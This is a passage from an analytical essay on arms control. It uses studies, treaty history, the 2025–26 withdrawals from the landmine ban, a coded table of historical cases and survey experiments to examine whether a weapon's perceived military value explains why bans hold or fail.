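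A group of active and retired officers agreed on the study's conclusions in February 1996, and by August 1997, 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. The officers accepted that anti-tank mines have military value but called the value of anti-personnel mines "questionable". They made one exception, because irregular forces had found the mines very useful for indiscriminate harassment.

This evidence predates the ban, so it cannot be a result of the ban. But the ICRC had already decided to campaign for prohibition, and the officers who endorsed the study did so in a personal capacity, unlike the government experts of 1994. Blagden's test was also hard to pass, because few weapons decide a war alone. A mine that saves a battalion a few hours adds some military value even if its side loses.

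### American and Canadian estimates

In 1996 the Dupuy Institute, an American military research organisation, estimated for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff how giving up anti-personnel mines would affect American casualties. Its director, Christopher Lawrence, recalls in *Mark Perry (and Landmine Restrictions)* (2021) that the team had eight days to do the work. They estimated that if every country gave up the mines, American casualties would fall by 2 to 5 per cent, because American forces usually attack and the mines mostly help defenders. If only the United States gave them up, its casualties would rise by about 3 per cent in a war like the one in Korea.

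These estimates roughly fit the simple game of mutual restraint, starting from a war in which both sides use mines. Giving up its own mines leaves the United States 3 per cent worse off, so v is about 3. Removing both sides' mines leaves it 2 to 5 per cent better off, so h, the harm from the enemy's mines, must be between 5 and 8. The figures come from hurried work on different kinds of campaign, but they imply that the United States would gain from a ban its enemies also kept. General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in February 1997 that he agreed the country should support a total ban.

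The institute went further in a 2001 study for a veterans' group that campaigned for the ban. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Mark Perry* (2021), the researchers thought that the United States could also do without ordinary anti-tank mines, and that mines are worth more to technologically weaker forces, defenders and guerrillas. They were less sure about scatterable anti-tank mines, which aircraft or artillery can deliver far from friendly troops. The Dupuy Institute's *More Conclusions on Scatterable Mines* (2021) reproduces their view that nothing completely replaced the air-dropped version, although it had obstructed both sides in the Gulf War.

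The National Research Council's committee was more cautious about giving up anti-personnel mines. It concluded that new tactics alone could not provide similar advantages by 2006 without significantly more troops. It also thought that America's newer mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, were militarily useful and no more dangerous to civilians than other weapons. But it expected one replacement, a system whose sensors would alert a soldier who would decide whether to fire, to match or outperform the older mines by 2006. Officials were considering a software switch that would let the system fire without the soldier, which would have made it a banned mine. The committee had no time for simulations, so it scored the options by judgement.

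Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who did run simulations, disagreed more sharply with Blagden. They wrote in *Battlefield Utility of Antipersonnel Landmines and Proposed Alternatives* (2002) that the presence or absence of anti-personnel mines had made a critical difference in many battles. They also thought that military writers of their day lacked combat experience with such minefields, which would make officers' opinions a weak guide. Their work supported the American delegation to a NATO study and a Pentagon programme to find alternatives.

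After Canada signed the ban, its defence department studied what military capability it had given up. Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, concluded that the mines had never won a war but had slowed small units, especially when laid with anti-tank mines, and that other weapons in combination could do this as well or better. Mines and booby traps nevertheless caused up to 11 per cent of American combat deaths in Vietnam, where the Viet Cong used them offensively. A follow-up, the *Tactical Impact of Removing AP Mines Study*, still described obstacles against infantry as an essential need.

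The studies measured different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Blagden asked whether the mines decided wars, and the National Research Council asked how many more soldiers an army would need without them. A small army defending a long border loses more by giving up anti-personnel mines than an attacking army with air superiority, which loses little.

### The Ottawa Convention and the states outside it

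In December 1997, less than two years after that review conference had refused a ban, 122 countries signed one in Ottawa. Military assessments changed less in that time than politics did. Campaigners, the ICRC and friendly governments had made the weapon politically harder for governments to defend. The 1996 studies helped them by weakening the claim that armies needed it.

The treaty entered into force in March 1999. Members had four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land. The negotiators refused to exempt self-destructing mines, partly because an exception for American and western European weapons would have invited more exceptions. This kept the prohibition clear but made it harder for the United States to join.

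President Clinton said the United States would sign the Ottawa Convention by 2006 if it found alternatives for Korea and for systems that mix anti-personnel and anti-tank mines, but it never signed. The Dupuy researchers called the Korean argument a red herring because the American stocks there were mainly for South Korean troops. By September 2000, every NATO member except the United States and Turkey had signed, as had every European Union member except Finland, which has a long border with Russia and joined later.

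China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states still outside the treaty, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026). Many of these states have large armies or hostile neighbours. The utility account predicts that such states would stay out. It also implies that the treaty's early success was partly due to who joined, since most members were giving up a weapon they did not expect to use.

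Human Rights Watch reports that members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines and that 157 of the 162 now say they have none in stock. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks in breach of the treaty.

### The minefields of 2022–23

Over the winter of 2022–23 Russian engineers laid deep belts of anti-tank and anti-personnel mines across southern Ukraine, alongside ditches and trenches. When Ukraine attacked there in June 2023, the mines disabled the leading tanks and mine-clearing vehicles, and Russian artillery, helicopters and drones hit the columns stopped behind them. The offensive gained only a few miles over the summer.

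The outcome was almost the opposite of that in Kuwait in 1991. Roy and Friesen had attributed Iraq's failure to its reluctance to patrol and defend its barriers and to the coalition's air superiority. Russia watched its minefields with drones and covered them with fire, and Ukraine did not control the air, so the same kind of weapon was much more useful.

Anti-tank mines, which every member of the Ottawa Convention may use, were mainly responsible for stopping vehicles. Anti-personnel mines became more important once armoured breaching had failed and Ukrainian engineers had to clear lanes on foot, often at night. Blagden had dismissed the argument that armies need anti-personnel mines to stop engineers from lifting anti-tank mines by hand, on the grounds that this situation was unlikely in armoured warfare, but it was routine by the summer of 2023.

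It is still hard to estimate how much the anti-personnel mines added to the defence, because they lay in the same belts as the anti-tank mines and were covered by the same guns. Drones may since have reduced their marginal value, because defenders can now use small explosive drones to attack soldiers on foot. But drones can also lay mines, which makes it cheaper and safer to put them in the enemy's path.

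Politicians drew stronger conclusions than this evidence supports. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* quotes Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, a senior member of the Polish parliament's defence committee, as saying that Ukraine used almost three million anti-personnel mines on its border at the start of the invasion and significantly delayed the Russians. The article gives no evidence for the number. If the number were right, Ukraine would have committed by far the largest breach in the treaty's history. Her claim still shows that at least one influential Polish legislator believed the mines had military value when Poland chose to leave the treaty.

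### Five withdrawals

A member may leave the Ottawa Convention six months after giving notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal at the end of December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five governments cited the threat from Russia and, according to UN News (2025), said the 2022 invasion had transformed their security. Poland also argued that obeying humanitarian limits while Russia ignored them created a dangerous military asymmetry. Kluzik-Rostkowska said that if war came, there would be mines on Polish soil, and the only question was whether all of them would be Russian.

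Her argument does not depend on the mines being very effective. Russia had never joined the treaty, however, so the asymmetry had existed since Poland became a member. The likelihood of war had changed, and with it the number of soldiers and weapons these governments thought they might need.

Plans to acquire mines suggest that the withdrawals were more than a political signal. According to The National, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from its own manufacturers, and officials have mentioned exporting some to allies. Those 15 million would equal more than a quarter of the mines that all members have destroyed since 1999. Finland plans to make one million, and Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire mines. Human Rights Watch does not list Estonia among the countries with such plans, so Estonia may have left mainly to keep the option open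 or to stand with its neighbours.

These plans, and statements that mines had worked in Ukraine, are evidence separate from the withdrawals themselves that governments saw mines as useful. But both came after 2022, and governments had reason to exaggerate the usefulness of mines to justify withdrawing.

### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. It announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, and The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) cites military analysts who thought this could help slow Russian advances. On 18 July, Ukraine said it was instead suspending the treaty for the duration of the war because Russia was using mines on a large scale.

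Campaigners reject the suspension, and the rule against withdrawing during a war would have little purpose if a government could escape it by calling its withdrawal a suspension. The mines Ukraine has since made and used include 3D-printed ones and ones dropped by drones. UN News also reports indications of new Ukrainian use in 2024 and 2025, before the announcement. Human Rights Watch had earlier reported that Ukrainian forces fired small scatterable mines around the city of Izium in 2022.

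Ukraine showed some restraint. Although it faced an invader that used anti-personnel mines freely, its government spent three years denying that it used them or avoiding the subject before it claimed a legal right to do so. But Ukraine was receiving weapons from countries that belonged to the treaty, and it might have lost support by openly breaking the ban. Its restraint therefore does not necessarily mean that it thought the mines were useless.

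### American policy

The United States has changed its policy on anti-personnel mines several times without a matching change in the evidence on their usefulness. In 2022 the Biden administration limited American use to the Korean peninsula. In November 2024 it decided to give the mines to Ukraine, and campaigners protested at the Mine Ban Treaty's review conference in Cambodia, as Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records.

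The Trump administration reversed the earlier limits in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), researchers who examined photographs and video think American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa Convention does not ban anti-vehicle mines, and the United States is not a member.

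American mines have little proven military benefit to set against these risks. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that opposes mines, cites a 2002 report by the US government's audit office. The auditors found that the Defense Department had no data showing that American mines had caused enemy casualties, destroyed equipment or restricted movement in the Gulf War. The mines may still have had some effect, but the lack of data suggests that the US military kept them without measuring their value.

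### Casualties and membership in 2026

The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, records at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025. This was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Of these people, 1,955 died. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children.

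Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the treaty, together accounted for half of the total. Syria's count rose mainly because people were returning to land mined in earlier years. The five withdrawals took effect too late to have caused the rise in casualties, which is better evidence of how long mines keep killing people after they have lost any military value.

The treaty had 166 members just before the exits took effect, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), against 162 now.

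### Who left and who stayed

Eight members had a land border with Russia in 2025. The table separates them from the other 158.

| Members in 2025 | Left | Claimed to suspend | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of Russia (8) | 5: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | 1: Ukraine | 2: Belarus, Norway |
| All others (158) | 0 | 0 | 158 |

The pattern supports the hypothesis that rising perceived value weakens a ban. The treaty was equally clear for every member, and the stigma was the same, but only states that feared a Russian invasion tried to get out of it. Belarus, a Russian ally with no such fear, stayed, which also fits the hypothesis. Researchers at the Dupuy Institute wrote in 2001 that mines are most useful to defenders and weaker armies, which in effect predicted this pattern.

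The simple game suggests why these members in particular left. Russia uses mines whatever its neighbours do, so giving up their own mines does not protect them from Russia's. Only k, the stigma and practical trouble, could then outweigh v. It easily did while invasion seemed remote, but not once these governments thought it possible.

The five withdrawals were not independent tests. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention in March 2025, and Finland announced its plans two weeks later. Each withdrawal made the next one less embarrassing, so the stigma may have fallen while the value of mines rose.

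Norway is the hardest of the eight for the utility account to explain, because it belongs to NATO and borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025, in line with the stigma account, that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. Norway also hosted the final negotiations in 1997, so its reputation was more closely tied to the ban.

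Military circumstances may explain part of the difference. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the thinly populated Arctic, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long. Mines would also be less useful against an invasion that bypassed Norway's border defences by sea or air. Norway risked less than Finland by keeping to its principles, but one such country is not enough to separate the two explanations.

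Lebanon is a different kind of counterexample. For years its government had said that the security situation prevented it from joining the treaty, but it approved accession in January 2026 and deposited the papers on 1 May, while fighting continued on its territory (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The treaty has bound it since 1 November. According to the Dupuy research, a weak state under attack should value mines. But mines from earlier wars still cover more than 15 square kilometres of Lebanon, and it says it has never produced any. Its army also had little part in the fighting. The government probably expected to suffer more from mines than it could gain from laying them.

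### Lithuania and cluster munitions

In March 2025 Lithuania had already become the first country to withdraw from the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, citing the same threat from Russia. The convention prohibits shells and bombs that scatter many smaller explosives over a wide area, some of which fail to explode and act like mines. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined. Russia and Ukraine, also outside the convention, had both used cluster munitions heavily, and in 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster shells because it was running short of ordinary ones. A cluster shell can hit scattered infantry over a larger area than a single explosion can, so its value to a country with limited ammunition is easier to see than that of an anti-personnel mine. Norway, where states signed the convention, stayed in this treaty too.

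### Mines under the four headings

The last comparison divides states by their situation, because the weapon and the rule were the same for all of them.

| States | Military value | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most members | Low, with little prospect of invasion | Anti-tank mines, sensors and guns | Little sign of it | Ban held and stocks destroyed |
| Five neighbours of Russia | Low until 2022, then high in their governments' view | The same, but needing more troops on long borders | Irrelevant, since Russia used mines anyway | Left lawfully in 2025–26 |
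| Ukraine | High, though hard to separate from that of anti-tank mines | Anti-tank mines and drones, which it also used | Irrelevant for the same reason | Broken while still bound |
| Norway | Probably some, on a short Arctic border | The same as for most members | Irrelevant for the same reason | Still a member |
| United States, Russia, China, India | High enough to refuse the ban | Self-destructing mines in the American case, which the treaty also bans | Little sign of it | Never joined |

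Perceived military value explains the timing and geography of the withdrawals better than the other accounts do. The mines' demonstrated value remains uncertain. Stigma probably helps explain why Norway stayed and Ukraine hesitated.

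## Comparisons across many weapons

Norway's decision to stay in the mine treaty has more than one explanation. Comparing many weapons should help, because the peculiarities of any one country or weapon then matter less. Several scholars who have made such comparisons all treat military value as important, but they disagree about how much it explains.

### How Watts and Crootof rank military value

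Watts reviewed weapons law from ancient bans on poison to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions and asked which features of a weapon make states willing to restrict it. He settled on six: how effective the weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies have adopted it, whether military hospitals can treat its wounds, whether it threatens the balance of power, and how notorious it is with the public. He writes that effectiveness "may be" the most important.

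Watts counts a weapon as effective if it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot, or if it can win a war. Incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside fortifications, which he thinks is largely why states agreed to limit their use near civilians but kept them for use against soldiers. Governments have believed that nuclear weapons can win a war, and he found that only the general principles of the law of war restrict their use.

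The other criteria are less consistent. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons, so a weapon's novelty is a poor guide to whether states will restrict it. The medical criterion is a better guide. In 1980, for example, states banned weapons that leave fragments X-rays cannot detect, which surgeons must search for by hand.

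Disruptiveness is harder to defend as a criterion. Watts expects disruptive weapons to escape control, as the crossbow did after the Church banned it in the twelfth century. Poison is a counterexample, because assassins could use it to kill rulers, yet states have long accepted a ban on it. Watts suggests that poison disrupts politics rather than battles. He may be right, but adding an exception for every contrary case would make the criterion impossible to disprove.

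Watts admits that politics, culture and religion may matter more than the weapon's own characteristics, and that limits on a weapon's use may work even where a ban would not. He also considers gas a weapon of little value, which the American experts who advised against banning it in 1921–22 would have disputed.

Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, examined nine attempted bans. Her list has eight traits that help a ban to succeed:

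- the weapon causes needless suffering
- it is inherently indiscriminate
- it is ineffective
- other weapons can do the same job
- the ban is clear and narrow
- an earlier rule covered the same weapon or a similar one
- the public and campaigners care about it
- enough states, including those that make or use the weapon, commit themselves

Crootof classes the bans on crossbows, aerial bombing, submarines and nuclear weapons as failures. She finds that most failed bans covered extremely effective weapons that could do something no other weapon of the time could. She quotes the writer M. W. Royse, who claimed in 1928 that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Royse counted the expanding bullet among the inefficient weapons, but British officers had thought it indispensable in colonial wars, so the rule's result depends on whose judgment of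 effectiveness one uses.

Crootof thinks Royse's rule is not entirely accurate and offers two possible exceptions. Chemical weapons have proved useful in many situations, yet she considers the ban on them one of the most effective. She also notes that in 2014 the United States promised to stop producing and acquiring anti-personnel mines while still arguing that they had military value. The mine example is weaker now because the United States has reversed its limits on mines and five of Russia's neighbours have left the mine-ban treaty, so chemical weapons remain her stronger exception.

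Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. But Crootof says in a footnote that she does not discuss the relative weight of her eight traits, and she later calls the commitment of states the best indicator of success. Commitment is close to what needs explaining, though, because a state that is committed to a ban will almost by definition keep it.

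The agreement among the three studies about military value is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. Scharre and Lamberth built their criteria on Watts's and Crootof's, and all three studies draw on many of the same episodes, including the crossbow, the submarine and gas.

### What Scharre and Lamberth's list contains

Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control works best when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its horribleness (its cruelty, its danger to civilians or the instability it causes). Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and verify that others do, and how many states must agree. They consider military value the most important part of desirability but do not claim that it outweighs every feasibility factor.

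They illustrate desirability by comparing nuclear weapons with gas. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but states have given up gas more readily because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective. The German sawback bayonet of the First World War is at the other extreme. Its serrated edge was for cutting wood and did little for a soldier in a fight. Germany withdrew the bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it.

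Their summary table lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. Grouping their verdicts gives these totals.

| Verdict | Up to 1945 | After 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Some or mixed success | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Failed | 5 | 1 | 6 |
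| Unknown | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 25 | 44 |

Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 26 (about 63 per cent) succeeded wholly or largely. The success rate was higher after 1945 (18 of 25) than before (8 of 16). But the later agreements have not faced a war between major powers on the scale of the two world wars, and several cover weapons that few governments were eager to deploy, such as those on the moon, in Antarctica or on the seabed. The higher rate therefore does not necessarily mean that states have become better at keeping their word. Scharre and Lamberth say that bans on extending warfare to new places have succeeded only where the line was clear and the military value low.

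They also conclude that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. None of the six tacit understandings or non-binding arrangements in their table failed. But a treaty leaves a text even when states ignore it, whereas historians may never hear of a tacit understanding that broke down after a month, so the table probably overstates how often such arrangements succeed.

The table lists why states wanted each limit but does not rate how valuable the weapon was militarily. It can show how often arms control has worked, but anyone testing whether military value affected the outcome has to add those ratings.

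### Valuable weapons that rivals limited anyway

Some entries clearly concern weapons that governments prized. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a whole class of land-launched missiles and lasted until 2019. A series of agreements from 1972 onwards limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026 after its only permitted extension.

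Scharre and Lamberth class the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on land-based missiles as Cold War successes that later collapsed, and the limits on nuclear forces as a success. These agreements contradict the claim that states restrict only useless weapons, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that states restrict only weapons of little marginal value. One more missile adds little if the rival builds one too, as with battleships in the 1920s. The 1987 treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. The missile defences of 1972 were so unreliable that the United States closed its only site a few years later.

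Still, officials on both sides had fought hard for these weapons, so low value cannot be the whole explanation. Only two governments had to agree, satellites could count many of the larger weapons, and the limits applied in peacetime, when neither army was under pressure to break them. Scharre and Lamberth think these conditions explain why such complicated rules could work between the superpowers when simpler rules on submarines failed in war. They blame the collapse of the missile treaties on a world with more than two military powers. China, for example, had never joined the 1987 treaty, so it was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

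A weapon's high military value may even help with inspection. Researchers writing in AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found that the most durable verification schemes arose when adversaries "had everything to lose from undetected cheating" and had no other way of detecting it. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, expect rivals to refuse inspections that expose military secrets. Both can be true, because a dangerous weapon gives a government more reason to inspect its rival and also more reason to keep the rival's inspectors out.

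### Military culture and control over violations

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, compared the rules on submarines, bombing and gas during the Second World War. The submarine rule collapsed while the gas rule held, even though the submarine rule was specific and permanent and the gas rule was subject to reservations. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the strength of a rule decided whether states kept it.

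Legro concluded that the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight, predicted behaviour better than the strength of the treaty did. The British air force saw bombing the enemy's homeland as its central purpose, while the German air force was more concerned with supporting the army. German submariners expected to wage war on merchant shipping. The British navy saw submarines mainly as support for its battle fleet and was slower to use them against merchant ships. No major army had planned its way of fighting around gas.

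Culture and military value partly overlap as explanations, because culture shapes what officers think a weapon is worth. The two accounts differ most when a service's beliefs conflict with the evidence. British bombing after the Butt Report fits the culture account well, since airmen who believed in bombing had a reason to change the target rather than the method, but the utility account also explains it.

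The culture account explains the American case less well. Before the war, American submariners trained mainly to attack warships, yet within hours of Pearl Harbor the navy ordered them to attack Japanese merchant ships. Japan's dependence on imports explains that decision better than American habits do.

Morrow compared compliance across the laws of war, not just those on weapons. He found that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties and generally ignored the limits on targeting civilians, while the rules on prisoners have worked in some wars and failed in others. *Assessing Variation across Issues* (Morrow 2014) uses case studies of bombing, gas, the treatment of civilians and war at sea to examine his statistical finding that rules work better when individual soldiers have less scope to break them.

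This explains why the rules on gas have been followed better than those on prisoners, but not why they have been followed better than those on submarines or the bombing of cities. Governments and senior commanders ordered the submarine and bombing campaigns too, apart from occasional attacks caused by navigation errors. Something other than discipline must account for that difference, and what governments expected to gain is a strong candidate.

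### Whether early rules last longer

When a rule is made might matter as much as which weapon it covers. A seminar led by the political scientist Neil Renic, announced by Oxford University, distinguishes rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, while it is new and not yet widespread, and after long and wide use. The seminar draws on a research project that covers six historical cases.

An early rule has an advantage, since no army depends on the weapon yet and few officers have built careers on it. But campaigners have no victims to point to, so they have sometimes relied on analogy. The title of a 1994 ICRC pamphlet paired the gas of 1918 with the lasers of the 1990s to remind readers of soldiers blinded by gas. Early drafters may also restrict the wrong thing, as the delegates of 1899 did when they banned gas shells but not gas cylinders.

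A weapon's high expected military value can also work in favor of an early ban, because states that expect the weapon to help their rivals more than themselves may support one, as Britain did over balloons in 1907. Their support may not be enough, because the ban also needs the states that expect to gain from the weapon.

Early rules can also influence later law even after the rules themselves fail. The 1899 ban on gas shells collapsed in 1915, but diplomats in the 1920s relied on it when they banned gas again. No government ratified the air rules of 1923, yet in 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This influence is a benefit of acting early, but the argument is hard to disprove because any failed rule might still inspire a successful one decades later.

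Whether a ban came before or after a weapon's effective use predicts little on its own in the cases examined so far. States banned blinding lasers, gas shells and bombing from balloons before any army had used them effectively, and only the laser ban held. Among the rules written after wide use, the 1925 gas protocol largely held on European battlefields, but the 1930 submarine rules collapsed.

### A count of 21 cases

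The table below codes 21 cases from the preceding sections, using the verdicts given there, as a rough test of the competing explanations. It leaves out the large powers that never joined the mine treaty, because their conduct cannot count as a failure of a rule they never accepted.

A weapon's military value counts as high if the governments concerned thought it would add at least something to their lawful arms. An enemy counts as able to respond in kind if a breach might lead an opponent who was holding back to use the same weapon or build more of it. Rules on use and limits on quantity count as partial rules. A rule counts as having failed if states bound by it broke it on a large scale, withdrew from it or refused to renew it.

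| Case | Perceived value | Good substitute | Enemy could answer | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets in battle | Low for most | Yes | Yes | Ban | Held |
| Exploding bullets against people | Low | Yes | Yes | Ban | Held in part |
| Exploding bullets against aircraft and vehicles | High | No | Yes | Ban | Failed |
| Blinding lasers | Low | Yes | Yes | Ban | Held |
| Gas, Europe 1915–18 | High | No | Yes | Ban | Failed |
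| Gas, European battlefields 1939–45 | Low | Yes | Yes | Ban | Held |
| Gas, Ethiopia and China | High | Yes | No | Ban | Failed |
| Gas, Iran–Iraq war | High | No | No | Ban | Failed |
| Gas, Syria | High | No | No | Ban | Failed |
| Tear gas, Ukraine | High | Yes | Yes | Ban | Failed |
| Submarines, 1914–18 | High | No | No | Partial | Failed |
| Submarines, rules of 1930 and 1936 | High | No | No | Partial | Failed |
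| Bombing from balloons | High by 1907 | Yes | Yes | Ban | Failed |
| Bombing of cities, 1939–45 | High | No | Yes | Partial | Failed |
| Number of capital ships | High | No | Yes | Partial | Failed |
| Size of capital ships and guns | High | No | Yes | Partial | Failed |
| Smaller warships | High | No | Yes | Partial | Failed |
| Mines, most treaty members | Low | Yes | Yes | Ban | Held |
| Mines, five neighbours of Russia | High | No | No | Ban | Failed |
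| Mines, Ukraine | High | Yes | No | Ban | Failed |
| Mines, Norway | High | Yes | No | Ban | Held |

Four conditions each predict that a rule will hold: the weapon has low military value, a good substitute exists, the enemy could retaliate, and the ban is outright. The opposite conditions predict that the rule will fail. The next table counts how often each prediction was right. The last column repeats the count for the 13 cases in which some evidence of the weapon's value predates the outcome, such as Holtzendorff's memorandum or the mine studies of 1996 and 2001. These cases are expanding bullets, lasers, European gas in 1939–45, both submarine cases, balloons, city bombing, the number of capital ships, smaller warships and the four groups of mine treaty members.

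| Prediction based on | Right in all 21 cases | Right in the 13 with earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | 20 | 12 |
| Substitute | 17 | 11 |
| Type of rule | 12 | 10 |
| Enemy's ability to answer | 12 | 8 |
| Guessing failure every time | 15 | 8 |

Perceived value does best in both columns, and Norway is the only case it doesn't fit. Counting "some" value as low would only move the error to Syria, because mines in Norway and gas in Syria are both coded as having "some" value.

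The lead is much smaller in the last column, where value beats the type of rule by only two cases. Most of value's lead in the full count comes from bans that failed, such as those on gas in Iraq and Syria. In those cases, the main evidence that the weapon was useful is that an army used it, which is circular.

A fairer comparison is limited to the nine cases in which states had an outright ban and faced an enemy who could respond to a violation. Five of these involved weapons seen as having little value, and all five bans held at least partly. In the other four cases (exploding bullets against aircraft, gas in 1915, tear gas in Ukraine and bombing from balloons), governments came to value the weapon and the ban failed. Neither the clarity of the ban nor the enemy's ability to respond can explain the difference within this group.

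Every low-value weapon on the list also had a good substitute, an outright ban and an enemy who could retaliate, so we can't tell from these cases whether low military value alone would be enough to preserve a ban.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

The count depends heavily on which cases it includes and how it classifies them. It classes the limit on capital ship numbers as a failure because Japan left, although the limit restrained the most prized weapon of its day for about fourteen years. It also omits three awkward episodes discussed in earlier sections: Britain's abandonment of the dum-dum in colonial wars, Germany's restraint with nerve agents, and Iraq's restraint with gas in 1991.

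Suppose one counts the capital ship limit as a success and adds those three episodes and the three Cold War nuclear limits as successes. Of the resulting 27 cases, perceived value predicts 19 correctly and the enemy's ability to retaliate predicts 18, assuming that Germany feared Allied nerve agents and Iraq feared the coalition's reply. Always guessing failure would be right in 14. This longer list is slanted against military value, because every addition is a valuable weapon that states held back. But a few defensible choices can almost erase the gap between the two explanations.

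The 21 cases are also not independent. They cover only about eight weapons, with six cases about gas and four about mines, and several took place in the same two wars. Splitting a weapon into separate cases can favour the utility account. Exploding bullets count as two cases because the ban held better for use against people than against aircraft, so the split follows the outcome. Anyone who chooses the cases or codes the value of gas in 1915 also knows the outcomes, which may influence their judgments.

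Valuable weapons seldom reach a treaty, which biases the count in the opposite direction. Nuclear-armed states have never accepted a ban on using their nuclear weapons, and in 1921 Britain could not persuade the other naval powers to abolish the submarine. When states do agree to limit a valuable weapon, conditions are usually exceptionally favorable, such as a small number of parties or ships that anyone can count. States can agree to limit low-value weapons without such conditions. A list of treaties therefore makes valuable weapons look easier to restrain than they typically are. A count of treaties alone probably understates how much military value matters, even if hindsight in the coding exaggerates it.

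The table has no column for stigma, although Scharre and Lamberth weigh a weapon's horribleness directly against its value. Most of the evidence for stigma in these cases is either the restraint itself or officials' public statements, so a stigma column would match the outcomes almost automatically.

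## Survey experiments on military advantage and public aversion

In the historical cases, a weapon's military value and its stigma changed together, or changed at the same time as many other things. In a survey experiment, researchers can change one and hold the other constant. Respondents read about a hypothetical strike and say whether they approve of it. The descriptions are nearly identical, but a computer randomly assigns each respondent to read that the strike is likely or unlikely to succeed. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if the people who read of better odds approve more, the difference in odds explains their higher approval.

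The researchers raise v, the weapon's added military value in the simple game, and test whether people's aversion to the weapon still outweighs it. Support should stay low however useful the weapon is if the aversion works as a taboo, but should rise with the advantage if people mainly care about results. Public disapproval is only one part of k, the cost of breaking a ban, but wartime leaders have taken it into account, as Churchill did when he dropped the idea of using gas in 1944.

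### Nuclear strikes

Survey experiments have studied nuclear weapons most often because they carry the heaviest stigma of any weapon, even though no treaty that the nuclear powers accept forbids them to use nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a scenario about a strike on an al-Qaeda affiliate and varied how effective nuclear and conventional weapons would be. Willingness to use nuclear weapons rose dramatically when they were better at destroying the target. The researchers concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and had few characteristics of a taboo. People who objected seemed to worry mostly that a nuclear strike would set a precedent and that other countries would later use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which is closer to fear of retaliation than to stigma.

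*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino in which most Americans surveyed backed a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians if it would save 20,000 American soldiers.

The public may not judge other countries' nuclear strikes more harshly either. Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in a 1950 American policy document that foreigners, especially West Europeans, would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. He tested this with surveys in the United States and India, randomly varying which country used the weapon. He reports in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use, and that support was no lower when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when their own government did. If governments expect allies and partners to condemn them, they may be overestimating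 this part of k.

None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, however. Allison and colleagues point out that support for nuclear strikes has generally been higher in experiments with non-nuclear targets than in those with a nuclear-armed enemy. The difference fits the retaliation account, although the scenarios also differ in other ways.

A person who approves of a nuclear strike in a survey may also want nuclear weapons banned. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, describe some research in which Western publics supported nuclear strikes and other research in which the same publics wanted to abolish nuclear arsenals. Public support for a prohibition in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that the public would object to breaking it.

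### Six weapons in one experiment

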